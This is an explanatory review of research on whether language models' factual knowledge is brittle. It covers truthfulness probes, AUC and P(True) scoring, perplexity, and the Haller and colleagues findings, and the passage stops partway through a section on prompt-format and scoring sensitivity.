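# Is the knowledge in language models brittle, or only their response to prompts?

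## What brittleness is, and how probes look for knowledge inside a model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and its parameters come to hold many facts. Brittleness is a large change in a model's answers or internal states after an input change that doesn't alter the meaning. Researchers usually provoke it with surface perturbations, which are edits to wording, spelling, punctuation, format or language that should keep the meaning the same.

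The false statement "Berlin is a city in France" can be rewritten with a typo ("Berlin is a citty in France"), in inverted word order ("A city in France, Berlin is") or in French ("Berlin est une ville de France"). A person who reads both languages rejects all four versions for the same reason. A language model may label the original false and one of the others true, or its confidence may drop from near certainty to about 50%.

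### Where the failure could lie

A model may get the misspelt sentence wrong for several reasons, and the answer alone isn't enough to identify which. Training may never have stored the fact in a general form, leaving the model with something closer to a set of familiar phrasings about Berlin and Germany that doesn't cover "citty". Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue for a fault of this sort in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. Alternatively, the model may have stored the general fact but fail to recall it when the wording is odd. Or it may recall the fact, and the error may arise later, in expression or scoring. For example, the layout of the question may bias the model towards one answer letter, or a marking script may reject a correct reply because it is a full sentence. The measuring tool can also be at fault. A classifier fitted to the internal states of tidy English sentences may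 misread the states that a French sentence produces, even when those states separate true from false well.

Researchers tend to stress one of these places, but more than one can be involved. A typo could weaken recall a little and throw off the classifier a lot. The French sentence might suffer from neither problem and still lose points in the scoring. To make progress, researchers need to look inside the model at what happens between the stored fact and the final answer.

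### From tokens to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A common word is often a single token. A misspelling like "citty" may break into two or three unfamiliar pieces, so one extra letter can change more of the input than it seems to on the page. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain, the model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Two things happen in every layer. A mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and engineers call the running total the residual stream:

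h(next layer) = h(this layer) + attention output + network output

An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. LLaMA-2-7B and OPT-6.7B, two small models used in early work on probes, each have 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

Information flows only from left to right. In "Berlin is a city in France", the activations above "Berlin" are the same whichever country follows, so they cannot reflect whether the sentence is true. The model has the whole claim only once it reaches "France" or a full stop after it, which is why most researchers use the last token as the readout position (the token whose activation they read). Rewording the sentence can change which word is there. In "A city in France, Berlin is", the readout position is still the end of the sentence,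 but the last token is now "is", which has no geographical meaning and a different grammatical role from "France".

### How a truthfulness probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to identify a property of a text from a model's activations, without access to the text itself. A truthfulness probe separates true statements from false ones.

Building one starts with labelled statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, made most of theirs from tables of facts. The row for hydrogen gives "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a value from another row turns it into a falsehood, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ended up with 6,084 sentences on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. The researcher feeds each sentence to the model, whose own parameters stay fixed, and records the activation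 h at the last token of some chosen layer. Then comes the classifier. In its simplest form it is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts this total, and the sigmoid converts the shifted total to a score between 0 and 1. A shifted total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, 0 gives 0.5 and −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until true statements tend to score high and false ones low. The trained w defines a truth direction in activation space, along which true and false statements separate.

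A classifier with thousands of adjustable weights can fit accidents of its training sentences, so it needs to be tested on statements it has not seen. Azaria and Mitchell trained theirs, a small neural network rather than the linear formula above, on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed on cities by learning what true sentences about cities look like. They also trained it with randomly shuffled labels. It then reached only 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, against 86.4% with the real labels, so it could memorise to some extent, but the real labels had a pattern it could learn.

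A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Early layers deal more with spelling and word identity, and the last ones with choosing the next token. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers in each model and got the best results from the middle layer of LLaMA-2-7B and the 20th of 32 layers in OPT-6.7B.

### Scoring with AUC, and asking with P(True)

Most of the evidence on brittle knowledge is reported as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The invented probe scores below are for six statements, first as written and then with a typo in each.

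| Statement | Truth | Score | Score with a typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is a city in Germany | true | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Lyon is a city in France | true | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Oranjestad is a city in Aruba | true | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Berlin is a city in France | false | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Lyon is a city in Peru | false | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Oranjestad is a city in Norway | false | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Three true and three false statements make nine true-false pairs. In the first column, the true statement has the higher score in eight of them. The exception is Oranjestad in Aruba, at 0.40, against Berlin in France, at 0.60. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. The typos raise every score but don't change the order, so the AUC stays the same. Accuracy falls, however, because with a cut-off at 0.5 the probe calls all six misspelt statements true. It labels three of them correctly, compared with four of the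 six plain statements.

Azaria and Mitchell saw this with real data. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had generated, their last-layer probe had an AUC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 62%, because it scored far too many sentences as true. When they used some of the sentences to pick a better cut-off, about 0.87, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. AUC is thus the better measure of separability, meaning how well activations can be used to tell true statements from false ones, but a poor guide to how a probe performs with a cut-off fixed in advance.

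The obvious alternative to a probe is to ask the model. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "correct" when asked whether a statement is correct or incorrect. In the version that Haller and colleagues adapted from Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022), the prompt shows the statement, offers the options (A) correct and (B) incorrect, and breaks off after the words "The statement is" and an opening bracket. Six worked examples come first. The researcher reads the probabilities of A and B as the next token and computes

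P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If a model given "Berlin is a city in France" assigns a probability of 0.06 to A and 0.54 to B, P(True) is 0.06/0.60, or 0.1. The calculation ignores the remaining 0.40, which is spread over all other tokens. Since P(True) is a score between 0 and 1, researchers can compute an AUC for it just as for a probe. But P(True) depends on prompt choices that a probe on the bare statement avoids, such as the answer letters, their order and the worked examples.

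A model's answers and a probe's readings of its internal state often disagree. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using the probabilities of the answers themselves instead of option letters. On one set of factual claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time and a linear probe was right 71.0% of the time. On a set of yes-no questions, the figures were 61.8% and 62.5%. Liu and colleagues found few cases where the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong, as would be expected if the model held the truth inside but output something else. Most of those cases came from the one set of factual claims. More often, either the probe or the model was unsure, or each did better on different questions. The probe also had the advantage of learning from many labelled examples, while the model had none.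 After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers were more accurate than the probe on two of the three datasets.

### Where truthfulness probes came from

In December 2022 Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, showed how to find a truth direction without any labels. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and fitted a linear probe to the model's activations for the two versions. The probe's two scores, p⁺ and p⁻, should add up to one, so the training loss includes a penalty of (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))². That penalty alone would allow a score of 0.5 for everything, so a second penalty, min(p⁺, p⁻)², pushes the lower score towards zero. To stop the probe from just detecting the word "Yes", they first subtracted the average "Yes" activation from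 the activation of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No".

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. The probe's accuracy also varied less across different wordings of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the answers. This looks like early evidence that wording affects the output more than the internal state. However, some of the probe's consistency came from the design, because it was trained on all the wordings for a dataset and Burns and colleagues normalised the activations separately for each one.

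Azaria and Mitchell followed in April 2023 with probes trained on labelled data. They reasoned that a model needs to represent whether a statement is false to predict what comes next, because text that states "The sun orbits the Earth" often goes on to call it an old misconception. On topics left out of their training data, the probes averaged 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model. OPT-6.7B was about 54% accurate when asked directly, with a few examples in the prompt.

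Their paper also contains a small test of brittleness. The probe gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a score of 0.99. With the surname misspelt as "Duarnt", the score fell to 0.71. The probe still classified the sentence as true, although the probability the model gave the whole sentence had dropped by a factor of about 190 billion. But "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for the same occupation, scored 0.05, so the probe classified it as false. These are single sentences, and the model may never have learned the word "basketeer", in which case the edit did not preserve the meaning for the model.

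In *The Geometry of Truth* (October 2023), Marks and Tegmark argued that in large enough models, much of the difference between true and false statements lies along a single direction in the activations. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2 on short, uncontroversial statements built from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Their simplest probe needs no fitting, because its truth direction is just the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements comparing numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

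In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues investigated why such a direction would exist. They trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a line, which improved its predictions of the text that followed. Azaria and Mitchell had guessed something close to this. Their probe is still in use. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from training data to model outputs, uses it to rank the options of multiple-choice questions, reading the final token at whichever layer gives the best AUC on held-out data.

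### What "the model represents truth" can mean

When a probe has a high AUC, people may conclude that the model "represents truth". They use that phrase for at least three claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that truth can be decoded, meaning that a classifier outside the model can recover it from the activations. A held-out test is enough to support this claim, but it does not show that the information affects what the model does. Liu and colleagues point out that a given probe's failure to find a feature also does not show that the model doesn't use it.

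Testing the stronger claim that the model uses the information requires changing its activations and seeing whether its answers change. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 a statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:", and recorded the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. They then added the probe's truth direction to the activations at the end of a false statement and measured the change in the answer on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats the false statement as true as confidently as it does a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with training statements about cities and their negations, the difference-of-averages direction scored 0.85. The direction from logistic regression, the linear probe described above, scored 0.33. The two directions classified these Spanish statements about equally accurately, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show how much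 the model's answers depend on the direction it finds.

The founding papers give mixed evidence on the claim most important to brittleness, that a model represents truth the same way across contexts. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 13-billion-parameter model, both kinds of sentence separated clearly into true and false, but in opposite directions, so true "larger" sentences lay on the same side as false "smaller" ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the directions agreed. A refitted probe, trained afresh on each kind of sentence, could do well in both models, but a transferred probe, trained on one kind and tested unchanged on the other, would risk getting the smaller model's sentences backwards. Findings across whole tasks also conflict. Burns and colleagues reported that their probes carried over well from one dataset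 to another, while *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that probes for errors in generated answers do not generalise across tasks.

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like. Accuracy requires that a decoder's readings be mostly right on questions the model ought to get right. Use requires that the representation help determine the output in the way a belief would. Coherence requires logical consistency, and the same reading for sentences with the same meaning, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. All four come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model meets them well enough for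 talk of belief to be useful.

They require both accuracy and coherence because a probe can easily meet either standard by accident. Accuracy can only be tested on settled questions, where true statements are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that tracks one of these properties instead of truth will score well until someone changes the sentences. The probes of Azaria and Mitchell, for instance, failed on statements containing "not". Coherence alone isn't enough either, because "most Westerners believe it" behaves almost as consistently as truth when statements are negated or rephrased.

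By these standards, a model that separates plain true and false sentences but not misspelt ones falls short first on coherence. The four Berlin sentences make the same claim, and a belief about Berlin should not depend on the spelling of "city". But Herrmann and Levinstein apply their standards to a representation together with the decoder that reads it. If the score for "Berlin is a citty in France" changes sharply, the activations may have lost the distinction between true and false, or they may still encode it in a form this probe cannot read.

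## The view that the knowledge itself is brittle

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each edited version of their data to try to rule out errors by the probe itself. A probe trained on thousands of misspelt statements should be able to tell true misspelt statements from false ones, if the activations still distinguish them. The retrained probes generally did worse the further the wording moved from ordinary text. The researchers concluded that language models may learn "shallow, non-robust knowledge representations" that work only when a statement resembles the training data.

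Other researchers had already found that typos and format changes alter benchmark scores. Haller and colleagues asked whether the cause is brittle performance, where a model has general knowledge but fails to apply it in a task, or brittle knowledge, which is itself tied to certain wordings. They think brittle knowledge is likely to play a key role, though they don't rule out other causes. Several research groups have argued that the later stages of training, which turn a raw model into an assistant, mostly draw out knowledge the model already has. If that knowledge is brittle, developers won't gain much from better ways of drawing it out.

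### A new probe for every edit

If a model's knowledge is general, its activations should separate true statements from false ones about equally well however the statements are worded. AUC measures this separation, so if it falls when the wording changes, that is evidence that the knowledge is not general.

Most earlier tests used transferred probes. Haller and colleagues object that such tests measure how useful the probe is, not how widely the model can apply its knowledge. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing "not", but refitted probes separated negated statements as well as they did the originals.

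Haller and colleagues apply one edit to every statement in a dataset, run the edited statements through the model, and record the activation of each statement's last token at one layer. They then split the statements into six parts, train a probe on five and measure its AUC on the sixth, repeating until they have tested on every part. They do this for every edit, model and dataset, and the full analysis covers more than 2,000 probes.

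They trained two kinds of probe. One is linear and follows the sigmoid formula given earlier. The other is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and it has about 1.1 million weights when the activation has 4,096 numbers. They also computed P(True), which requires no probe training.

Two features of the design favour the unedited statements. For most models, Haller and colleagues tried six layers, kept the one with the best AUC on the original statements, and used it for all the edited versions, even if another layer would have suited those better. They also mixed the topics, so a probe could be trained on some statements about hydrogen and tested on others, whereas Azaria and Mitchell tested each probe on a topic it had never seen. With mixed topics, a probe may learn to associate certain strings of words with the label "true", and typos break up those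 strings. AUC would then fall even if the model knew as much as before. Haller and colleagues do not measure either effect.

### Models, statements and edits

The ten models come from four families with freely downloadable parameters. Four are Llama models from Meta, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Two are Gemma 3 models from Google, with 4 and 12 billion. The other four, from the Allen Institute for AI, are two versions of OLMo with 7 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion. All but the base version of OLMo were further trained to follow instructions. All ten date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

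True-False, the simplest of the four datasets, is a collection of short factual sentences built by Azaria and Mitchell. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects, from school level to professional level. OpenBookQA has science questions that often require some reasoning as well as recall, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. Haller and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into true or false items by joining each question to one of its candidate answers and counting the pair as true if the answer was right.

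The table shows how the edits that should keep the meaning affected the non-linear probe on True-False statements in Llama 3.1 8B. The examples are invented.

| Edit | Example | Average perplexity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 random character errors | Berlin is a citty in Frence | rises | falls in proportion |
| A stray punctuation mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters | Berli.n is ,a cit;y in !Franc.e | rises | falls in proportion |
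| Inverted "Yoda" word order | A city in France, Berlin is | rises | falls in proportion |
| Machine translation into French or Spanish | Berlin est une ville de France | no measurable rise | falls more sharply |

The same number of character errors can be mild or severe, depending on the length of the statement. "Berlin is a city in France" has 26 characters including spaces, so five errors affect about one character in five. Five errors would barely alter an MMLU question that quotes a long historical passage.

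### Perplexity as distance from the training data

To compare such different edits, Haller and colleagues needed a common scale for how far a statement is from the text a model learned from. Most developers don't publish their training data, so they used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens) )

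The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The formula for perplexity averages the logarithms of these probabilities, changes the sign and converts the result back from logarithms. Suppose a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If a typo splits the last token into two unfamiliar pieces with probabilities of 1/64 and 1/8, the product of all four probabilities is 1/4,096. The fourth root of 4,096 is 8, so the perplexity doubles.

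Hila Gonen and colleagues (2023) had already found that models perform worse on prompts with higher perplexity, and Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues (2022) had found that models do better at numerical reasoning when the training data covers a prompt well. Perplexity measures a prompt's distance from the training data only if the model summarizes that data reasonably well. This is less certain for the nine models further trained as assistants, because that training changes the probabilities they give to plain sentences.

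OLMo allows a direct check, because its developers published its training text, Dolma. For each statement, Haller and colleagues counted how often every run of six tokens occurs in Dolma, averaged the counts and took the logarithm. Across the different versions of the True-False dataset, the correlation between this score and OLMo's average perplexity was −0.69. A negative correlation is expected, since text that is common in the training data should have lower perplexity. But the correlation seems to be based on only twelve versions of the dataset, since it has ten degrees of freedom, and it leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

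They also repeated the main analysis for OLMo 7B Instruct using the counts instead of perplexity. AUC again fell as statements became less like the training text, with slopes of 0.91 for the non-linear probe and 0.36 for P(True). These slopes are positive because a higher count means more familiar text. Haller and colleagues describe this decline as more pronounced than the one measured with perplexity, but the perplexity slopes they cite, −0.46 and −0.64, are for Llama 3.1 8B. The perplexity slopes listed for OLMo 7B Instruct are −1.37 and −0.54, both steeper than the count-based ones. The count-based results therefore don't show that perplexity understates the decline.

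### What happened to AUC

Haller and colleagues plotted AUC against average perplexity, with one point for each version of a dataset, and fitted a straight line. They used the line's slope, β, to measure robustness. A model whose knowledge generalizes should have a slope near zero, and a more negative slope means AUC falls faster as the text becomes less expected.

Llama 3.1 8B separated the original True-False statements almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.96 on all three measures. Its slopes, with standard errors, were as follows.

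| Measure | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | −0.46 ± 0.08 | −0.42 ± 0.15 | −0.87 ± 0.25 | −1.89 ± 0.51 |
| Non-linear probe | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| P(True) | −0.64 ± 0.09 | −1.25 ± 0.51 | −0.78 ± 0.23 | −1.95 ± 0.61 |

These values come from the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the two probes' values when it compares the three measures on True-False, giving −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the non-linear one. The difference is smaller than either standard error, so the conclusions are the same whichever version is right.

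The linear and non-linear probes have similar slopes on every dataset. If an edit had only curved the boundary between true and false, the non-linear probe should have done much better than the linear one. There is no sign of this at the layer and token the probes use. P(True) also declines, and since it involves no fitting, the decline cannot be due only to edited activations being harder to learn from. P(True) is sensitive to its prompt, but the probes do not have that weakness.

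The pattern holds for most of the other models. Across the ten models and four datasets, 38 of the 40 slopes for the non-linear probe are negative, and 32 are at least about two standard errors below zero. Of the other eight slopes, six are from the Gemma models and two are from OLMo 2 13B.

Gemma 3 4B has an almost flat slope on True-False, at −0.07 ± 0.07. This could be a counterexample to the idea that language models in general have brittle knowledge, but it is good evidence of robust knowledge only if AUC started high. If AUC started low, there was little separability to lose. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason. Its AUC on the original statements was only 0.59, so it could not fall far and would have looked misleadingly robust. The same may be true of Gemma. For the linear probe, Gemma 3 4B has a slope of 0.00 with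 a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets, and Gemma 3 12B has the same on three. A working probe's AUC would vary at least a little from one edit to the next, so these probes probably never learned to separate true from false in any version of the statements. The non-linear probe did respond to the edits in Gemma 3 12B, so the Gemma results still have some value.

### How far separability falls

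According to the abstract, the representations of truthfulness "collapse" as statements become less like the training data. A slope cannot establish such a collapse, as three hypothetical models illustrate.

| Model | Average perplexity | AUC | Slope with both axes standardised | AUC change per unit of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 | −1 | −0.002 |
| B | 10, 20, 30 | 0.98, 0.78, 0.58 | −1 | −0.020 |
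| C | 10, 11, 12 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 | −1 | −0.020 |

Only model B collapses, ending not far above guessing. Standardising both axes, which converts each value to a number of standard deviations from the average, makes the three models look identical. The raw slope distinguishes A from B but makes C look as bad as B, although C has lost a tenth as much AUC. C's slope is steep only because its perplexity barely changed. Conversely, a model whose perplexity jumps with every edit will have a gentle slope even if its AUC falls a long way. This complicates every comparison between models, because each model's perplexities are calculated from its own predictions.

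Haller and colleagues also do not make clear what kind of slope they report. They call β a standardised slope, but with both axes standardised and only one predictor, the slope equals the correlation and must lie between −1 and 1. Several of theirs fall outside that range, including −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B on True-False and −5.30 for the same model on MMLU. They must have scaled the axes in some other way, which they do not explain. Without the scale, readers cannot convert a slope of −0.43 into an amount of AUC lost. The graphs show the AUC of each edited version, but the tables list only slopes and AUCs for the original statements.

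Dividing a slope by its standard error removes the problem of scale. The ratio measures how clearly AUC declines, though not how far. For the non-linear probe in Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio is about 6 on True-False and about 3 on MMLU, so the evidence for a decline is clearer on True-False, even though the MMLU slope is four times as steep. For Gemma 3 4B on True-False, the ratio is 1, which is no evidence of a decline.

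The MMLU slope also changes within the paper, from −1.76 in the main comparison of datasets to −0.53 in a later analysis that compares all questions with those the model answered correctly. The choice of topics may explain this, since the main comparison uses only 11 MMLU topics, including three of the four with the steepest slopes, while some of the later analyses use the full set. The P(True) slope changes from −1.95 to −0.59, so both slopes shrink to about 30% of their earlier size. Both measures share the perplexity axis, so the likely cause is a different spread or scaling of perplexity rather than a change in how either measure responds to the edits. A smaller inconsistency is that the abstract mentions five evaluation datasets, while the body describes four.

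None of this undermines the finding that AUC declines, which holds in most models and on all four datasets. But it is still unclear whether a typical edit lowers an AUC of 0.96 to 0.90 or to 0.60. At 0.90, the model would still separate most true statements from false ones, and "shallow" would be a strong word for its knowledge.

### Translation lowers AUC without raising perplexity

For typos, stray punctuation and inverted word order, AUC fell in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation into French and Spanish did not measurably raise average perplexity, but it had a more pronounced effect on AUC.

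This result supports the claim that knowledge is tied to the form in which the model learned it. Translated sentences are usually easy to read, so their meaning is mostly intact, yet the model's activations separate true from false ones less well. But the result also weakens part of the case, because it shows that distance from the training data, as measured by perplexity, is not the whole explanation. Haller and colleagues conclude that representations may degrade rapidly even when the translated text is still relatively close to the training data.

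Perplexity may be the wrong measure here. "Oranjestad est une ville d'Aruba" is an ordinary French sentence, so a model trained on plenty of French will assign it low perplexity, even if the training data rarely mentions Oranjestad in French or states this fact only in another language.

The way models split words can also hide a rise in perplexity. Tokenisers built mainly for English tend to split foreign words into more pieces, and the pieces after the first are often easy to predict. In the earlier example, three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 gave a perplexity of 4. If the last word splits into two pieces and the extra piece has a probability close to 1, the product is still about 1/64, but the formula now takes a fourth root instead of a cube root. The perplexity drops to about 2.8, although the text as a whole is no easier to predict. Average perplexity is therefore safer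 for comparing two English versions of a statement than for comparing English with French.

Translation errors could explain some of the drop in AUC. Haller and colleagues used a machine translation model, NLLB-200, and a mistranslated technical term can turn a true statement into a false or meaningless one.

### Whether the edits keep the meaning

The same worry applies to the other edits. If a typo destroys the meaning of a statement, the model has no fact left to recognise, so a lower AUC is not evidence that its knowledge is brittle.

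Short factual sentences are easy to damage because their truth often depends on one word or number. "Lyon is a city in Peru" has 22 characters, and four of them spell the country. If five errors land at independent random positions, the chance that at least one hits "Peru" is about 63%. Many readers would still guess the country from "Peeu", but fewer would from "Pru" or "Pebu". Errors in numbers are worse because they can leave a sentence readable but change whether it is true. In "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", the chance that at least one of five random errors hits the final digit is about 14%. If the digit becomes a 7, the sentence is false but still labeled "true", so a probe that correctly gives it a low score loses points.

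A simple calculation shows how much AUC can fall through damage to the text alone. Suppose half the statements are true, and a share q of both the true and the false ones become unreadable. The probe gives these a score picked at random from the scores of all the readable statements. If the readable statements have an AUC of A, then

AUC after editing = (1 − q) × A + 0.5 × q

With A = 0.96 and q = 0.2, the true-false pairs divide up like this.

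| Pair | Share of all pairs | Chance that the true statement scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both readable | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| One readable, one unreadable | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Both unreadable | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The 0.73 in the middle row is an average of two cases. Half the time, the random score comes from a statement of the same kind as the readable one it is paired with, and the chance is 0.50. The other half of the time, it comes from a statement of the opposite kind, and the chance is the usual 0.96. Multiplying each row's share by its chance and adding the results gives an AUC of 0.868, down from 0.96, although the model's knowledge has not changed.

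The formula can also be used in reverse to find how much damage would produce a given fall in AUC. Unreadable text could account for a drop from 0.96 to 0.914 if it affected 10% of the statements. For a drop to 0.75, it would have to affect about 46%. Lost meaning is therefore a plausible explanation for a mild decline, but a poor one for a collapse, unless the edits are very destructive. If a share q of the true statements instead become false and keep their old labels, the same formula applies, but half as many damaged statements produce the same fall in AUC.

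Haller and colleagues don't report asking human readers whether a sample of the edited statements kept their meaning, or measuring how well humans judge true and false on the edited text. A meaning check isn't hard to design. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a study across languages, scripts and rewordings, native speakers compared each original sentence with its paraphrase. They answered yes or no to whether both sentences make the same factual claim and whether a native speaker could have written the paraphrase. They were told not to reject a pair just because the wording, word order or style was different. When a paraphrase failed on either question, they wrote a corrected version. If it was too broken to judge, they answered "no" to both. If readers checked the edited True-False statements this way, the share of pairs with a "no" on meaning would give a rough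 estimate of q.

Without that estimate, the slopes for typos are hard to interpret. Each extra error makes a statement less like the training data and also more likely to have lost its meaning. Perplexity rises in either case, so a line fitted to perplexity and AUC cannot show whether unfamiliar wording or lost meaning caused the change in AUC.

The inverted sentences are better evidence on this point because they should contain the same words as the originals, although the probe reads a different last token. AUC also fell on translated sentences, which keep most of the original meaning. So lost meaning is unlikely to explain the whole decline, though it may explain much of the drop from four or five typos in a short sentence.

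### Cues that have nothing to do with truth

An edit can also lower a probe's AUC by removing clues unrelated to truth. Benchmark writers may word true answers differently from false ones, for example by making them longer or more cautious, and these differences in style can raise the AUC. When typos or translation blur them, the AUC falls, which looks like a loss of knowledge.

TruthfulQA has this problem. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), an audit using only surface features of the text separated the benchmark's true answers from its false ones with an AUC of 0.715. After a clean-up that reduced the benchmark from 790 pairs of answers to 476, the same audit scored 0.528, close to guessing. Haller and colleagues used TruthfulQA, and the original AUCs of Llama 3.1 8B on their four datasets range from 0.75 to 0.98. If style alone gives an AUC of 0.715 on a dataset, much of a probe's apparent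 success there could come from style. Repeating the experiment on the cleaned pairs would test this. True-False should be less vulnerable because most of its false statements are true ones with a single value swapped, but AUC declined there too.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found much more stability with a different set of rewordings. The researchers trained a probe on the activations of correct and incorrect answers, then tested it on answers to new questions, reworded by adding phrases such as "To be precise" or "Simply put". The probe had an AUC of 0.926 on the reworded answers, which they describe as a 7.2% degradation. A probe refitted to the reworded answers might have done better. In the part of activation space that the probe uses, the difference between correct and incorrect answers accounted for about 17 times as much variance as the difference between phrasings.

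This is compatible with the view of Haller and colleagues, because "Simply put" is a common phrase that leaves the answer unchanged, including its last token, so the reworded text stays close to what the model saw in training. But it does rule out a broader reading of their title, that any change in surface form would disrupt the internal distinction between true and false. Their claim is about unfamiliar wording, and the evidence for it comes mostly from edits that few people would make on purpose.

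### Artificial edits and natural rewordings

Haller and colleagues name the artificial edits as a key limitation. They accept that users are unlikely to type a punctuation mark every five characters, and they say they used the noise to push statements away from the training data, not to test realistic use. They would have preferred to reword statements in rare but natural ways. But it is difficult to automatically generate paraphrases that reliably keep the meaning and are unusual enough, and they left this for others.

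*FLUKE* (2025), a framework for testing how models respond to controlled linguistic changes, found that natural changes that kept the meaning did more damage than random punctuation. If the same is true of internal representations, the slopes for stray punctuation understate the effect of ordinary variation in language. But the *FLUKE* tests scored the models' answers, and an answer can change for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge.

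## The view that prompts and scoring cause most of the variation

A benchmark score depends on the prompt template and the scoring program as well as on what the model knows. The template surrounds each question with fixed text, such as an instruction, labels for the answer options and a cue like "Answer:". The scoring program decides whether the reply is right. Some researchers argue that scoring creates most of the brittleness others have reported, and that models' answers are fairly stable. The evidence supports this view well for changes to the template, but much less for changes to the question itself.

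### Early findings on format and instructions

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, including capital letters, spacing, the numbering of options and the punctuation after a label. They tested ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points in one format, another format reversed their order by at least two points about 14% of the time.

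In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with reworded instructions. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" cut the performance of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28%. The same change raised the performance of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model from the same family, by 46%, so neither word was simply clearer than the other.

Both groups used strict automatic scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked whether the right answer had the highest probability among the valid options. On 29 of their 39 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues accepted a reply only if it matched the expected text exactly, a rule they called "somewhat strict" but fair.

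### How scoring can mark a right answer wrong

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that methods like these exaggerate how sensitive models are to prompts. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Where a benchmark and model allowed it, they compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by a language model. This judge is given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and assesses whether the reply means the same as the correct answer.

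They blame two kinds of automatic scoring. One is rigid text matching. In NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, the usual score measures how many words the reply shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". Half of the reply's words are in the reference (precision), and half of the reference's words are in the reply (recall). The score combines the two:

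F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.5

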